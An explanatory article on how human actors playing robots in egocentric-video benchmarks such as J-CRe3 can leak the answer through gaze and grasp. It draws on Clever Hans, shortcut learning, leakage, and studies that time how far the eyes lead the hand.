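# Shortcut cues in benchmark data staged with human actors

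## How and why people are recorded in the role of a robot

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, which researchers use to score and compare AI models. Some benchmarks for household robots consist of video in which a person plays the robot and carries out someone else's requests. One of these is J-CRe3, the "Japanese Conversation dataset for Real-world Reference Resolution". Its makers, Ueda, Habe and colleagues (2024), describe a difficulty with it in *J-CRe3*. In a scene with several cups, the master of the house says "Fill the biggest cup with water", and the person playing the robot looks at the biggest cup and picks it up. That person wears the camera on their head, so the biggest cup is then prominent in the video. A model that has to identify the cup the master meant could pick the one in the person's hand without comparing sizes.

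The person who plays the robot, here called the robot actor, understood the request, and the recording contains traces of that understanding. An actor cue is a look, a turn of the head or a grasp that comes from the actor's knowledge of the answer. Ueda and colleagues tested for the effect of such cues by scoring early and late frames separately. How much a cue could raise a score depends on the benchmark's task and scoring rules.

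### The task and its score

Reference resolution is the task of finding the referent of a word or phrase, which is the object or place it refers to. In J-CRe3, the model receives some dialogue and a picture, and has to put a box around the referent in the picture. The pictures come from egocentric video, which is recorded by a camera worn on the head and shows roughly what the wearer faces.

A predicted box almost never matches the correct one to the pixel, so researchers measure the overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the two boxes share, divided by the area that they cover together. It is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical ones. Ueda and colleagues set the threshold for a correct box at 0.5, a common choice. Suppose the correct box around the biggest cup is 100 by 100 pixels, and the model's box is the same size but 25 pixels too far to the right. The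 boxes share 75 × 100 = 7,500 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 7,500 = 12,500. The IoU is 0.6, so the model's box counts as correct. If it were 40 pixels off, the IoU would be 6,000 / 14,000, or about 0.43, and it would not count.

Models of this kind propose many boxes for a phrase and rank them by confidence. Recall@k is the share of references for which a correct box is among the k highest-ranked boxes. If the correct object is the biggest cup, and the model ranks a small cup first and the biggest cup second, the reference counts as a miss for Recall@1 and a hit for Recall@5. If the test has three more references, and the model ranks a correct box first for two of them and finds no correct box for the third, Recall@1 is 2/4 = 0.5 and Recall@5 is 3/4 = 0.75.

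The score doesn't depend on how the model chose the box. A model that compares three cups gets the same point as one that boxes whatever the hand is holding. Timing also matters, because each spoken phrase corresponds to several frames. Ueda and colleagues looked for the referent in every frame from the start of one utterance to the start of the next, and those frames can show the robot actor already doing what the master asked.

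### Making J-CRe3

The dialogues began as scripts. Ueda and colleagues showed 101 crowdworkers photographs of the rooms and objects, and collected 180 scenes between a robot and its owner. Each scene had 10 to 16 utterances, with the actions in brackets. Writers of the living-room scenes were given a list of things the robot could do, from pouring drinks to putting children to bed, and were told to imagine a robot as intelligent as a human, able to work out from context what a vague "this" or "that" meant. The scripts were therefore written for a robot that already had the skill the benchmark is meant to measure.

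The researchers discarded scenes that could not feasibly be staged, contained too few referring expressions or described the situation in too little detail, and edited the rest to sound more natural. Atuhurra, Kamigaito and colleagues, who later extended the dataset, report in *J-ORA* (2025) that 142 scenarios remained. The dataset Ueda and colleagues describe has 93 dialogues.

Five actors performed the scripts in pairs, one as master and one as robot. The team furnished a single laboratory room of about 6.5 by 6.8 metres as a living room, a dining room and a kitchen, without walls between them. Both actors wore microphones. The robot actor also wore a wide-angle GoPro camera on the head, and four fixed cameras filmed the whole room from the ceiling. In a Japanese paper published a year earlier, *実世界における総合的参照解析を目的としたマルチモーダル対話データセットの構築* (植田, 波部 and colleagues, 2023), the same team explained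 that they asked the performers to memorise the script as far as possible so that their behaviour would look natural. This probably helped the acting, but it also means that the robot actor could know a request before the master had spoken it.

In one sample script, the master is packing a doll and wants tape. The robot asks where it is, and the master points to a shelf and guesses that the tape is in the cupboard on the right. In the stage direction that follows, the robot goes to the shelf and takes the tape. The dataset omits such directions, which were used only for the recording. A model therefore gets only the words and pictures, without the actor's advance knowledge of how the scene would go.

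The team annotated one frame per second of video from the robot actor's head camera, so the view in every annotated frame follows the actor's head. This came to 11,062 frames over about three hours. They also transcribed 2,131 utterances and recorded when each began and ended, which was necessary for sorting the frames into earlier and later ones. Software proposed boxes around objects, and people corrected them. Each object kept one identity number throughout a video, so when an annotator linked the word "cup" to a box in one frame, the link applied to that cup in every other frame. The ceiling cameras were used only to help annotators with objects that were hidden or out of view.

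Japanese speakers often leave out a word that the listener can supply, such as the object of a verb. A master can say こっちに持ってきて, roughly "bring over here", and the robot has to work out what to bring.

J-CRe3 covers these cases by linking the verb to the box of the missing object. According to *Disambiguating Reference in Visually Grounded Dialogues through Joint Modeling* (2025), earlier datasets had dealt with pronouns but not with omissions. Ueda and colleagues count 7,177 references to omitted objects in J-CRe3, compared with 1,568 in which a phrase refers to its object directly. An actor cue seems likely to help most with omissions, because if the words never mention the tape, the hand reaching for it may be the clearest sign of it in the recording.

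Other researchers have since built on the dataset. Atuhurra and colleagues kept the original dialogues and pictures and added descriptions of the objects, such as colour, material and position. In *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026) used images from J-CRe3 in a new benchmark of 480 items on ambiguous requests. They paired the images with newly generated instructions, so the actor in the picture is no longer responding to the request under test and may just as well be grasping the wrong object. They call J-CRe3 "an egocentric human-robot interaction dataset", a description that does not mention that a person played the robot.

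### Why use a person

Researchers most often cite cost as the reason for recording people in the role of a robot. Bu and Ju (2024) write in *SSUP-HRI* that datasets of physical interaction between people and robots are scarce because collecting data with robots in real time is inefficient, and that many researchers record two people instead, hoping the results will carry over to robots. Atuhurra and colleagues write that recordings with a real robot are valuable but expensive, and that researchers without a robot turn to role-play. Recording actors isn't cheap either. Ueda and colleagues name cost as a limitation of their own dataset, which they consider too small to train a model on its own.

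In *RoboVQA*, Sermanet, Ding and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind compared how quickly data can be collected with robots and with people. They recorded video of everyday errands in three office buildings, such as clearing up a spill or restocking a cart. A remotely operated robot did some of the errands, and a person did the others with a bare hand or a grasping tool. Compared with the usual method of setting up and recording one short step at a time, their approach gathered data 2.2 times as fast with the robot and 13.8 times as fast with people. People carried out 2,896 of the 5,246 long episodes. The researchers' explanation is that humans are "already expert of their own embodiment" and need neither training to use an arm nor repairs to it.

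A person can also do things that the robot cannot do yet. In the doll script, the robot shreds magazines, fetches bubble wrap, tapes a box shut and carries it to the front door. To film this with a machine, a team would first have to build one that could do all of these tasks, and the dataset is meant largely to help build such a machine.

Researchers also use a person in the robot's role because people talk more fully to a partner who keeps up with them. Wollowski, Berry and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot that untrained users could address in their own way, so they began by recording how two people solve a task together (*A Data-driven Approach Towards Human-robot Collaborative Problem Solving in a Shared Space*).

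This last reason is weaker than the other two. *SCOUT* (Lukin, Bonial and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research which found that people instruct robots differently from how they instruct other people. If so, natural speech to a human partner does not represent what a robot will hear. The reason is weaker still for J-CRe3, because crowdworkers wrote the master's lines while imagining a robot, and the actors learned them. The wording is therefore neither spontaneous talk between two people nor what someone would say to an actual robot.

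### Other recordings with a person as the robot

Wollowski and colleagues planned their "human-as-a-robot" method as the first of three stages. A person first plays the robot, the recordings are then used to train a simulated robot, and a physical robot comes last. They restrict the person to match the later robot. In the laboratory version, a barrier hides all but the person's hands and arms, and in the online version, the "robot" player never learns the goal.

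For *AIR-Act2Act*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2020) recorded people acting out good manners for a robot to learn. They recruited 100 elderly people and two college students to perform ten short scenes five times each, for a total of 5,000 samples. In the script, the student is a "partner performing as a robot", who bows when the elderly person comes in, shakes an offered hand, or scratches its head when stared at. Ko and colleagues then converted the student's movements into joint angles for NAO, a small humanoid robot, but left out the legs because of the difficulty of keeping the robot balanced. The student's recorded movements thus also serve as the correct answers that a robot should learn to produce.

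For *DYAD*, Ajikumar, Qorbani and colleagues (2026) recorded one trained helper, who wasn't pretending to be a machine, assisting people as they assembled a gearbox. The recordings span 20 sessions and almost six hours, and are meant as training material for robots and augmented-reality assistants. The researchers wanted to capture the helper's decisions, such as whether to speak or to lend a hand, and they warn that "human physical actions are not robot commands". The person receiving help wears the head-mounted camera, so the helper's gaze doesn't control where the camera points, as it does in J-CRe3, although the helper's hands can still come into view.

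### The difference from the Wizard-of-Oz method

Another method, the Wizard-of-Oz study, has a similar purpose but hides the person. *I Am the Robot* (Thunberg, Alissandrakis and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a study in which users believe they are dealing with an autonomous system while a human operator controls it. Researchers again use a person because robots can't yet do what the study needs. In Thunberg and colleagues' study, operators in another room steered Pepper, a humanoid robot, with virtual-reality equipment, and 10 of the 11 users took the robot to be autonomous.

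In SCOUT, a collection by Lukin and colleagues, 93 participants gave spoken instructions to a distant robot that was exploring a building, real in some experiments and simulated in others. In most of the experiments, two hidden operators shared the robot's role. One interpreted the instructions and answered by text message, and the other drove with a joystick. The collection contains 278 dialogues with 89,056 utterances. Bu and Ju used the same method outdoors, steering two trash barrels on wheels around a public square in New York. Their operators had to stay within sight of the robots for safety, so they hid the controllers or wore sunglasses to make it less obvious where they were looking.

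The Wizard-of-Oz method has a clear advantage for speech because participants choose their own words and address what they believe is a robot. In J-CRe3, the actor playing the master recites lines to another actor.

A hidden operator understands the request as well as a robot actor does, and can also give the answer away in the pictures by driving towards the right doorway or turning the robot's camera to the right object. But the robot's limited movements restrict how much the operator can reveal. Pepper turned its body only when the operator's head had turned by more than 45 degrees, and the trash barrels could only move. When a robot actor wears a camera on the head, the camera follows every head movement, and the hands in front of it are human.

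## When an actor's cue counts as a shortcut

An actor cue depends on what the actor knows. A look or reach is an actor cue if the actor would have looked or reached somewhere else had the master meant a different cup and the kitchen been otherwise the same. The actor need not intend to help anyone, or notice having done so. Other things in a picture can also help a model find the right cup. For example, it may be the only cup in good light, or the closest to the camera when the recording starts. These aren't actor cues, because they would have been the same if the master had meant a different cup.

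### Clever Hans

Psychologists met this problem long before anyone recorded data for household robots. In 1904, a horse in Berlin called Hans seemed able to read, count and add, and gave most of his answers by tapping with a forefoot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had trained him and believed in his abilities. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse with the same kinds of question, both when the questioner knew the answer and when he did not. For the sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number to the horse, so neither man knew the total.

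| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading numerals on cards | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among placards | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders, so that the horse could hear the questioner but not see him. Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he could not see the questioner, and 50 of 56 when he could. In another 11 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had glimpsed the questioner.

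The horse was reacting to small movements. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. They didn't know they were doing this, and Pfungst did it himself before he discovered the signal. Pfungst confirmed the explanation by making the movements on purpose. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20.

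One of the tests was similar to reference resolution. Von Osten laid out a row of five to eight coloured cloths and told Hans, from ten paces away, to fetch a certain colour. He turned his head and body towards the cloth he wanted, and the horse walked in that direction. The mistakes are consistent with Hans following this cue. In 73% of von Osten's 63 failed trials, Hans went to the cloth right next to the correct one, whatever its colour. When Pfungst arranged the cloths in heaps, so that the questioner could face a heap but not a single cloth, Hans went to the right heap and brought the wrong cloth. A model that relied on the direction of an actor's head would probably also choose objects next to the correct one.

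The robot actor in J-CRe3 is like Hans's questioner, and the model is like Hans. The comparison is imperfect because Hans got almost nothing right without his cue, while a model that uses a cue may also have some real skill with words. But Pfungst's experiments show how hard it is to keep the answer out of a scene when people in it know it. Hans once got 4 of 14 calendar questions right although the questioner did not know the answers. His keeper, who was standing by, happened to know those dates. Pfungst concluded that nobody present should know the answer, but both actors in J-CRe3 had learned the script.

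### Shortcut, spurious correlation, leakage, confound

Researchers use several terms for this kind of problem. The terms are easy to confuse because they can all apply to the same video frame.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real use. In its toy example, a small neural network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns to classify by position, so it scores well on new pictures with the same layout but does no better than guessing when the shapes are no longer confined to those corners. Position worked as well as shape on the training pictures, so nothing in them indicated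 that shape was the intended rule.

In the cup scene, the shortcut would be the rule "choose whatever the hand is holding". The grasp is what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut opportunity, something in the data that makes an unintended solution possible. Dataset makers can create that opportunity, but whether a model learns the shortcut depends on the model and its training.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the answer that holds in the dataset but not where the model will be used. An actor's cue can fit this definition even though the link is causal rather than coincidental, since the actor picks up the biggest cup because it is the right one. The link fails only when no informed actor is present, as in a robot's normal use.

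An actor cue is harder to expose than a more ordinary spurious correlation because it survives a change of scenery. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows partly by the grass around them and fail when the cow is on a beach. A tester can discover this with a few beach photographs. But if researchers recorded a new test set with other kitchens, cups and actors, the actor's hand would still go to the right cup as long as the new actors knew the answer. Similarly, the horse Clever Hans could perform for several people besides his owner because they all made the same movements, though his success with them looked like evidence of intelligence.

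Leakage is information about the answer that reaches the model during a test and would not be there in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. Their preprint of that work, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), traces leakage to the way researchers collect, sample or process their data. In one of their examples, researchers tried to predict which patients had high blood pressure, and one of the inputs was whether a patient took drugs for it. A patient usually takes those drugs because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Similarly, the hand is on the cup because a person has already worked out what the master meant.

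Kapoor and Narayanan call such an input an illegitimate feature. They treat it separately from a test set that does not represent the situation researchers make claims about. J-CRe3 arguably has both problems if someone uses it to predict how well a robot will understand requests. Keeping the test videos out of the training set prevents the best-known form of leakage, but the hand will still be in the test picture.

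Kapoor and Narayanan wrote about scientific findings that rest on a model's performance, so applying their categories to a robot benchmark goes a little beyond their subject. Their main advice, that researchers should justify each feature they use, still applies well. They give no general list of illegitimate features because the judgement depends on the problem.

A confound is a second factor that varies with the one under study, so that either could explain the result. The cup the master wants determines both the words "the biggest cup" and where the actor's hand is. If a model chooses the right cup, it is impossible to tell from the score alone whether the model used the words or the hand. The confound exists even if every model tested so far has ignored the hand, because it limits what someone can conclude from the score.

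### The argument and its premises

The case for distrusting a score on acted recordings has four premises:

1. Researchers take the score as evidence that the model can link words to objects.
2. The actor's behaviour depends on which object is the right one.
3. The model can see that behaviour.
4. A robot in use has no informed actor to watch.

If all four are true, the score can overstate the skill.

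The first premise, about purpose, is true of Ueda and colleagues' benchmark because they want robots to connect what a user says with what the camera shows. It would be false for a company that wanted software to label finished videos of people following instructions, because such software ought to use the hands. The purpose can also vary between tasks that use the same pictures. The pictures that Atuhurra and colleagues reused from J-CRe3 still show the actor's hands. Which cup the actor is holding probably matters little for their object identification task, but it could matter a great deal for their reference task.

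The second premise holds only for some phrases. A request to fill a cup sends the actor to that cup. But in another utterance from J-CRe3, the speaker asks whether a notebook and a mobile phone should go on the table in the next room and a remote control on the sofa. The actor can't look at or hold all five things at once, and the table is out of sight. The model that Ueda and colleagues tested on this utterance wrongly put a box, with high confidence, around a table that was in view. It seems to have matched the word "table" to the nearest table rather than followed the actor.

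Whether the actor's behaviour is available to the model depends on the model's input. Ueda and colleagues tested a model that takes one still image at a time, together with the text of two consecutive utterances. A still image can clearly show a hand around a cup but not a turn of the head, though the object may appear nearer the middle of the picture as a result, or larger as the actor approaches. The head camera does not record where the eyes point, and its lens is wide enough to take in the whole room from a corner, so an object can be in the picture without the actor having turned to it. Grasping is therefore likely to be a stronger cue than looking for this model.

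The fourth premise is strongest when a robot has heard a request but not yet acted on it. At that point no hand is on the cup, and the robot needs the answer before it can move. The premise is weaker for later moments and for robots that work among people.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that the score can be too high, because a model may not use a cue that is available to it. Ueda and colleagues started from a model trained on ordinary captioned photographs, which may have taught it little about hands. They then trained it further on 75 of their own dialogues, which gave it a chance to learn about them. Cups and mugs were still among the objects the model found least often, so any help from the actors' hands was not enough to make them easy to find. The researchers suggest that cups and mugs are hard to find because they are small and tend to stand beside others of the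 same kind.

Geirhos and colleagues adapt a principle from animal psychology and recommend not crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its behaviour just as well. This is a sensible way to assign the burden of proof, but it can't show whether a particular model took the shortcut. Pfungst settled that question for the horse Hans by blocking his view and then giving false signals.

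### Four cups

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that every test frame shows four cups. In 60% of the frames, the actor is holding the right one, and in the others the actor is holding nothing. A model ignores the words. It picks the held cup if there is one and otherwise guesses. It is right in all of the first group and in a quarter of the second, so its score is

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70.

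In a kitchen where no one is holding a cup, the same model is right 25% of the time. A second model, which ignores hands and correctly interprets 70% of the requests, also scores 0.70 on the benchmark and keeps that score in the kitchen. Anyone who saw only the benchmark scores would think the two models were equally good.

Most models that use the cue would also get some information from the words. Let *h* be the share of frames in which the actor holds the right cup, and let *a* be the model's accuracy when it has only the words. If the model picks the held cup whenever there is one, its score is *h* + (1 − *h*)*a*, which overstates its real accuracy by *h*(1 − *a*). With *h* at 0.6, a model whose real accuracy is 0.5 scores 0.80, and one whose real accuracy is 0.9 scores 0.96. The cue raises the weaker model's score more, which shrinks the gap between the two from 0.40 to 0.16.

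Following the hand would help a model less in real recordings. An actor may still be holding the tape from the last request when the master mentions something else, and a model that follows the hand then loses a point. The model also has to draw its box accurately enough to count.

### Pointing on purpose

Using a person's body to find an object is not always a shortcut. Several benchmarks are designed to measure how well a robot follows a pointing finger. Pointing is legitimate in them because the person who points is the user, and real users point too.

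In *YouRefIt*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) asked online workers to film themselves at home or in an office, using speech and pointing together to refer to objects for an imagined person behind the camera. The workers produced 4,195 clips. After each reference, the worker tapped the object to confirm it. Annotators used the taps to draw the correct boxes, and the researchers then discarded the taps. The pointing and the tapping were both deliberate gestures by someone who knew the answer. But a person who asks a robot for a cup may well point at it and is unlikely to walk over and tap it first, so a model given the taps would have information that it would lack in use.

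Chen and colleagues also erased the people from the pictures, filled in the background, and trained two existing models on the altered images. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, one model's accuracy fell from 30.4% with the original pictures to 16.4% with the altered ones, and the other's fell from 34.9% to 25.7%. This is a good result for YouRefIt because it shows that the models used the gestures. A similar drop after erasing the robot actor's hands from J-CRe3 would be a reason to distrust the score.

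Newer datasets make the gesture necessary. For *Listening with the Eyes*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) recorded one person directing another with phrases such as "Put this here", and told the speakers to avoid describing the objects. The benchmark has 811 clips in English and Chinese. For each "this" or "here", a model has to choose the right object or place from a list, mark it in the picture, and say when the gesture happened. People got all three right 96.9% of the time. The best model in the study, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 17.0% when given the video with sound.

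Zhou and colleagues argue that in many benchmarks the instruction describes the object so fully that a model can find it from the language and ignore the gesture. This is the reverse of the complaint about J-CRe3, since they treat the words as the shortcut. The two complaints don't contradict each other, because Zhou and colleagues want to measure whether a model can connect speech to gestures, while Ueda and colleagues want to measure whether it can connect words to objects.

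Even when a gesture is a legitimate cue, the score may not measure how well a model reads it. In *Beyond Language*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 15,338 images, some real and some artificial, that show a hand pointing from the wearer's point of view. They tested models with only a phrase such as "this boy", with only a box marking the hand, and with neither. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, found the right object in about 56% of cases with neither, 65% with the phrase, and just under 60% with the box. The high score with neither has at least two possible explanations. The pointing hand was presumably still visible in the picture, so the model could have followed it without the box. But about 47% of the dataset is in the category "person", so choosing a person would also have been a good guess.

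### Glances, colleagues and the robot's own view

Whether a cue counts as a shortcut depends on whether the robot would have it in real use and on what skill the score is supposed to measure, not on whether the user meant to communicate. Suppose a user asks for "the cup" and glances at it without meaning to, much as von Osten cued Hans. A robot standing in front of the user would see the same glance in real use, so it would be odd to forbid the robot from using it. But Hans always had his cue when he performed, and he still wasn't doing arithmetic. Similarly, a robot that follows glances may be very good at finding what people want, but its success is poor evidence that it understands their words.

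Whether a cue counts as a shortcut also depends on which sensor records it. In *Embodied Referring Expression Comprehension in Human-Robot Interaction*, Islam, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) recorded 66 people giving instructions to a robot in 13,990 interactions. A camera on the robot filmed the speaker, who wore glasses that tracked their gaze and filmed their own view. A glance is fair evidence if the robot's camera picks it up, but the same glance measured by the glasses is leakage if the eventual users won't be wearing them. Islam and colleagues encouraged people to use gaze and pointing in some sessions and gave no guidance in others. The unguided sessions are the better source for how often people spontaneously look at what they want.

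If the master asks another person for the biggest cup and the robot has to bring the matching saucer, the robot can wait to see which cup the person takes. As in J-CRe3, the person's hand reveals the answer because the person understood the request. Here, however, the person will also be present when the robot is at work, so the fourth premise is false and the cue is legitimate. A benchmark for this skill should still be described as measuring how well a model infers a request from someone's response to it. J-CRe3's head-camera video would suit this test poorly because the hands appear where the robot's own would be.

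A robot's camera may also be pointing at a cup because the robot has searched for it. The picture might look much like a late frame from J-CRe3, with one cup large and central. The robot can legitimately use everything it learned during the search, including the sizes of the other cups. But in J-CRe3 a person who knew the answer aimed the camera, whereas the robot's own software aims its camera and may point it at the wrong place. If the robot has turned to a small cup by mistake, a model that picks the most prominent cup will repeat the mistake.

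## How gaze and grasp reveal the referent, and how early

A robot actor who is asked for the biggest cup looks at it, turns towards it, reaches out, takes hold of it and carries it to the tap. Any of these steps could reveal which cup was meant, but some are barely visible on a head-worn camera, and some can happen before the master has finished speaking.

### What the head camera records at each step

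*On the Visuomotor Behavior of Amputees and Able-Bodied People During Grasping* (Gregori, Cognolato and colleagues, 2019) timed these steps to help engineers design better artificial hands. Participants sat or stood at a table and followed spoken instructions to grasp or use household objects, such as a mug or a key. They wore glasses that tracked their eyes, measured their head movements and filmed the scene in front of them.

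For the 30 able-bodied participants, the head typically began to move 20 milliseconds (ms) after the eyes, and the arm 120 ms after the head. In a quarter of the trials, though, the head started at least 300 ms before the eyes. The hand reached the object in the video a median of 561 ms after the eyes first settled on it, and the middle half of the trials ranged from 321 to 842 ms. According to *Mechanisms of Visuomotor Interception*, a review of how people catch and hit moving things, the eyes usually arrive first because they are light and jump to a new point in 40 to 60 ms, while the arm is heavy and slow. The size of the lead depends on the situation, according to the same review.

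A head camera follows the head, not the eyes, so an actor can look from one cup to the one beside it without visibly changing the video. *An Outlook into the Future of Egocentric Vision* (2023), a survey of research on such video, describes methods that estimate the wearer's gaze from the position and motion of the hands, but these only help once the hands are in view.

Turning the head pushes other things to the edges of the frame or out of it, and a fast turn may also blur the image. Participants in Gregori and colleagues' study turned their heads until the object was roughly central, then kept them still if they were using the object where it stood.

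An object's position near the middle of the picture can be a strong clue that it is the referent. *TAVIS* (Spigler, 2026) measured this for simulated robots that had learned from human operators. The operators steered the robot's neck with a headset, and a marker in the middle of the display kept their eyes still, so they had to turn their heads to look at anything. When the head camera settled before a grasp, it pointed a median of 7.5° away from the target, compared with 52° at the start. In 81% of episodes, the target was the object nearest to the camera's line of sight, against 34% expected by chance. A rule that chose the object nearest the middle of the picture would therefore have done well without using any words. It would probably do worse on J-CRe3, where the actor's eyes were free to move without the head.

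As the actor walks up and reaches, the object grows in the picture. Its apparent width is roughly inversely proportional to its distance, so a cup that is 100 pixels wide from two metres away is about 400 pixels wide from half a metre. A larger object is also easier to box correctly. In the earlier example, a box that was 25 pixels off had an IoU of 0.6 for a cup 100 pixels across. For a cup 400 pixels across, the same error gives

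(375 × 400) / (2 × 400² − 375 × 400) = 150,000 / 170,000 ≈ 0.88.

A model could therefore score better on late frames just because the object is closer, even if it never uses the hand as a clue.

The hand then enters the picture and touches the object, which singles the object out but also hides part of it. Gregori and colleagues counted the hand as having arrived when its outline came within 5 pixels of the object's outline. They note that this doesn't prove a completed grasp, because the hand and object can overlap from the wearer's viewpoint. In a still frame, a hand passing in front of a small cup to reach a bigger one may appear to be taking the small cup.

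While the actor carries the cup, it moves with the hand and the background shifts behind it, but the actor may already be looking elsewhere. In Gregori and colleagues' study, participants who had to move an object sideways began shifting their gaze to the destination about 200 ms before their hand reached the object. If the actor's head follows their gaze, the tap is in the middle of the picture while the hand is still on the cup. The hand is then a good guide to the referent of "the cup", but the middle of the picture is a better guide to the referent of "the tap".

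J-CRe3 has one annotated frame per second. At a table, the actor can go from the first eye movement to touching a cup in under a second, so a model may get one frame with no visible cue and the next with the hand already on the cup. The head turn and the approach are more likely to appear in separate frames when the actor has to cross the room.

### How soon listeners look

Psychologists have measured the start of this sequence in visual-world experiments, which track people's eyes as they listen to sentences about things in front of them. Tanenhaus, Spivey-Knowlton and colleagues (1995), in *Integration of Visual and Linguistic Information in Spoken Language Comprehension*, gave people instructions such as "Touch the starred yellow square". Listeners looked at the right block an average of 250 ms after the end of the word that singled it out. If only one block had stars, that word was "starred",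 so their eyes could move before the speaker reached "square".

When Tanenhaus and colleagues asked listeners to pick up the candy, the listeners' eyes moved towards it 145 ms after the end of the word. An eye movement takes about 200 ms to prepare, so the listeners must have recognised the word before it ended. When there was also a candle on the table, whose name starts with the same sounds, their eyes moved to the candy 230 ms after the end of the word.

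*Eye Movements as a Window into Real-Time Spoken Language Comprehension* (Eberhard, Spivey-Knowlton and colleagues, 1995) describes a helmet with a small camera that filmed the scene from the listener's position, and an eye tracker that added cross hairs to show where the listener was looking. J-CRe3's head-camera video is similar but has no cross hairs.

Early looks can also be wrong. In another of Tanenhaus and colleagues' experiments, six people heard "Put the apple on the towel in the box" with two apples in front of them, one on a towel and one on a napkin. They looked at the wrong apple in 61% of trials, and in 42% when the wording was the clearer "the apple that's on the towel". They were considering both apples until the words ruled one out. A model that treated every first look as the answer would often be wrong, at least with listeners who don't know the instruction in advance.

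Listeners can also look at an object before anyone names it. Altmann and Kamide (1999), in *Incremental interpretation at verbs*, showed 24 students pictures on a screen, such as a boy sitting among a cake, a toy train, a toy car and a balloon. The students heard either "the boy will eat the cake" or "the boy will move the cake", and judged whether the sentence could apply to the picture. Only the cake was edible. On average, the students began moving their eyes to the cake 85 ms before the start of the word "cake" when the verb was "eat", and 127 ms after the start of the word when the verb was "move".

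Altmann and Kamide then repeated the experiment with 24 other students, who only had to look and listen.

| | "eat" | "move" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average first look, with a judgement to make | 85 ms before "cake" began | 127 ms after |
| First look came before "cake" | 54% of trials | 38% of trials |
| Average first look, without a task | 291 ms after | 536 ms after |
| First look came before "cake" | 32% of trials | 18% of trials |

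The verb made a difference in both experiments, but without a task the average look no longer came before the noun. A robot actor has a task, so the first experiment is probably more relevant. However, the students were looking at a small screen and hardly needed to move their heads, so a head camera might have recorded none of these looks.

### How far the eyes lead the hand

Gregori and colleagues found that gaze led by about half a second, which is at the short end of the range. They placed the objects within reach and asked for one action at a time. People doing a longer task look further ahead.

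In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the gaze of people remotely operating a real two-armed robot. The operators wore a virtual-reality headset with an eye tracker, saw through the robot's head camera, and moved its arms with hand controllers. In one task, they cleared a table by putting the dishes in one bin and the rubbish in another. Their gaze settled near the next object a median of 1,667 ms before the gripper closed on it (n = 1,194), and near its destination a median of 933 ms before the gripper opened (n = 1,093).

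These figures are based on the last sustained look before each event. Zhou, Yan and colleagues counted a look as sustained if the gaze stayed within 150 pixels of the spot, in an image 2,160 pixels wide, for at least five frames in a row, or about a sixth of a second. The 1,667 ms can include the time the operator spent guiding the arm towards the object. Working through a robot may also lengthen the lead compared with using one's own hands. The operators had the same instruction throughout, so the figures reflect how people plan a chore, not how fast they respond to a spoken word.

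The longest delays between looking at an object and grasping it come from recordings of people at home. In *HD-EPIC* (Perrett, Darkhalil and colleagues, 2025), nine people wore eye-tracking glasses in their own kitchens for at least three days, without a script. The researchers identified when the wearers first looked at an object before picking it up, leaving out cases where this made no sense, for example because the object was out of view. The wearers looked at 94.8% of the remaining objects before picking them up, on average 4.0 seconds ahead. They also looked at 88.5% of the places where they were about to put something down, on average 2.6 seconds ahead.

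*Prime and Reach* (Hatano, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar measure to HD-EPIC and four other datasets, mostly combining pick-ups and put-downs. The average lead was between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds, depending on the dataset.

| Source | Who | From | To | Typical lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gregori and colleagues | People at a table, following spoken instructions | First look at the object | Hand reaches it in the video | 0.56 s (median) |
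| Zhou, Yan and colleagues | Remote operators clearing a table | Start of the last sustained look | Gripper closes | 1.67 s (median) |
| Spigler | Remote operators of simulated robots | Head camera settles | Gripper closes | About 2.1 to 2.7 s (medians) |
| Perrett and colleagues | People in their own kitchens | First look at the object | Pick-up | 4.0 s (mean) |
| Hatano and colleagues | People in five datasets | First look at the object or place | Pick-up or put-down | 1.5 to 4.5 s (means) |

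The reported leads vary partly because the studies define them differently. Hatano and colleagues searched the ten seconds before each event for the first moment when the gaze crossed the object, so a glance that happened to pass over a cup counts as a look at it. This makes the lead longer than the time the person had been planning to take the cup. Only Spigler measures the lead from a head movement, which is what a head camera would pick up, but his operators had to turn their heads to look around.

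I expect the figure for J-CRe3 to fall between the table-top and kitchen figures, because the actors had a furnished room to walk around in, but each request was for a fairly short action.

### What an onlooker can tell from a look

A look is useful as a cue only if it narrows down the options. In *Action Anticipation*, Duarte, Raković and colleagues (2018) tested how much people can read from a look. They filmed an actor sitting at a round table with three other people. The actor picked up a ball and either put it down in front of one person or handed it to that person, which makes six possible actions. The actor received the instructions through an earpiece, in random order.

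Fifty-five viewers then watched clips that began when the actor took the ball. The clips stopped as soon as the actor's eyes had moved to the goal, after the head had also turned, or after the arm had also started to move. From the eye movement alone, viewers picked the correct action out of the six about 50% of the time (chance was 16.7%) and the correct direction 85% of the time (chance was 33%). Adding the head turn improved their judgement of direction by only about another 15%.

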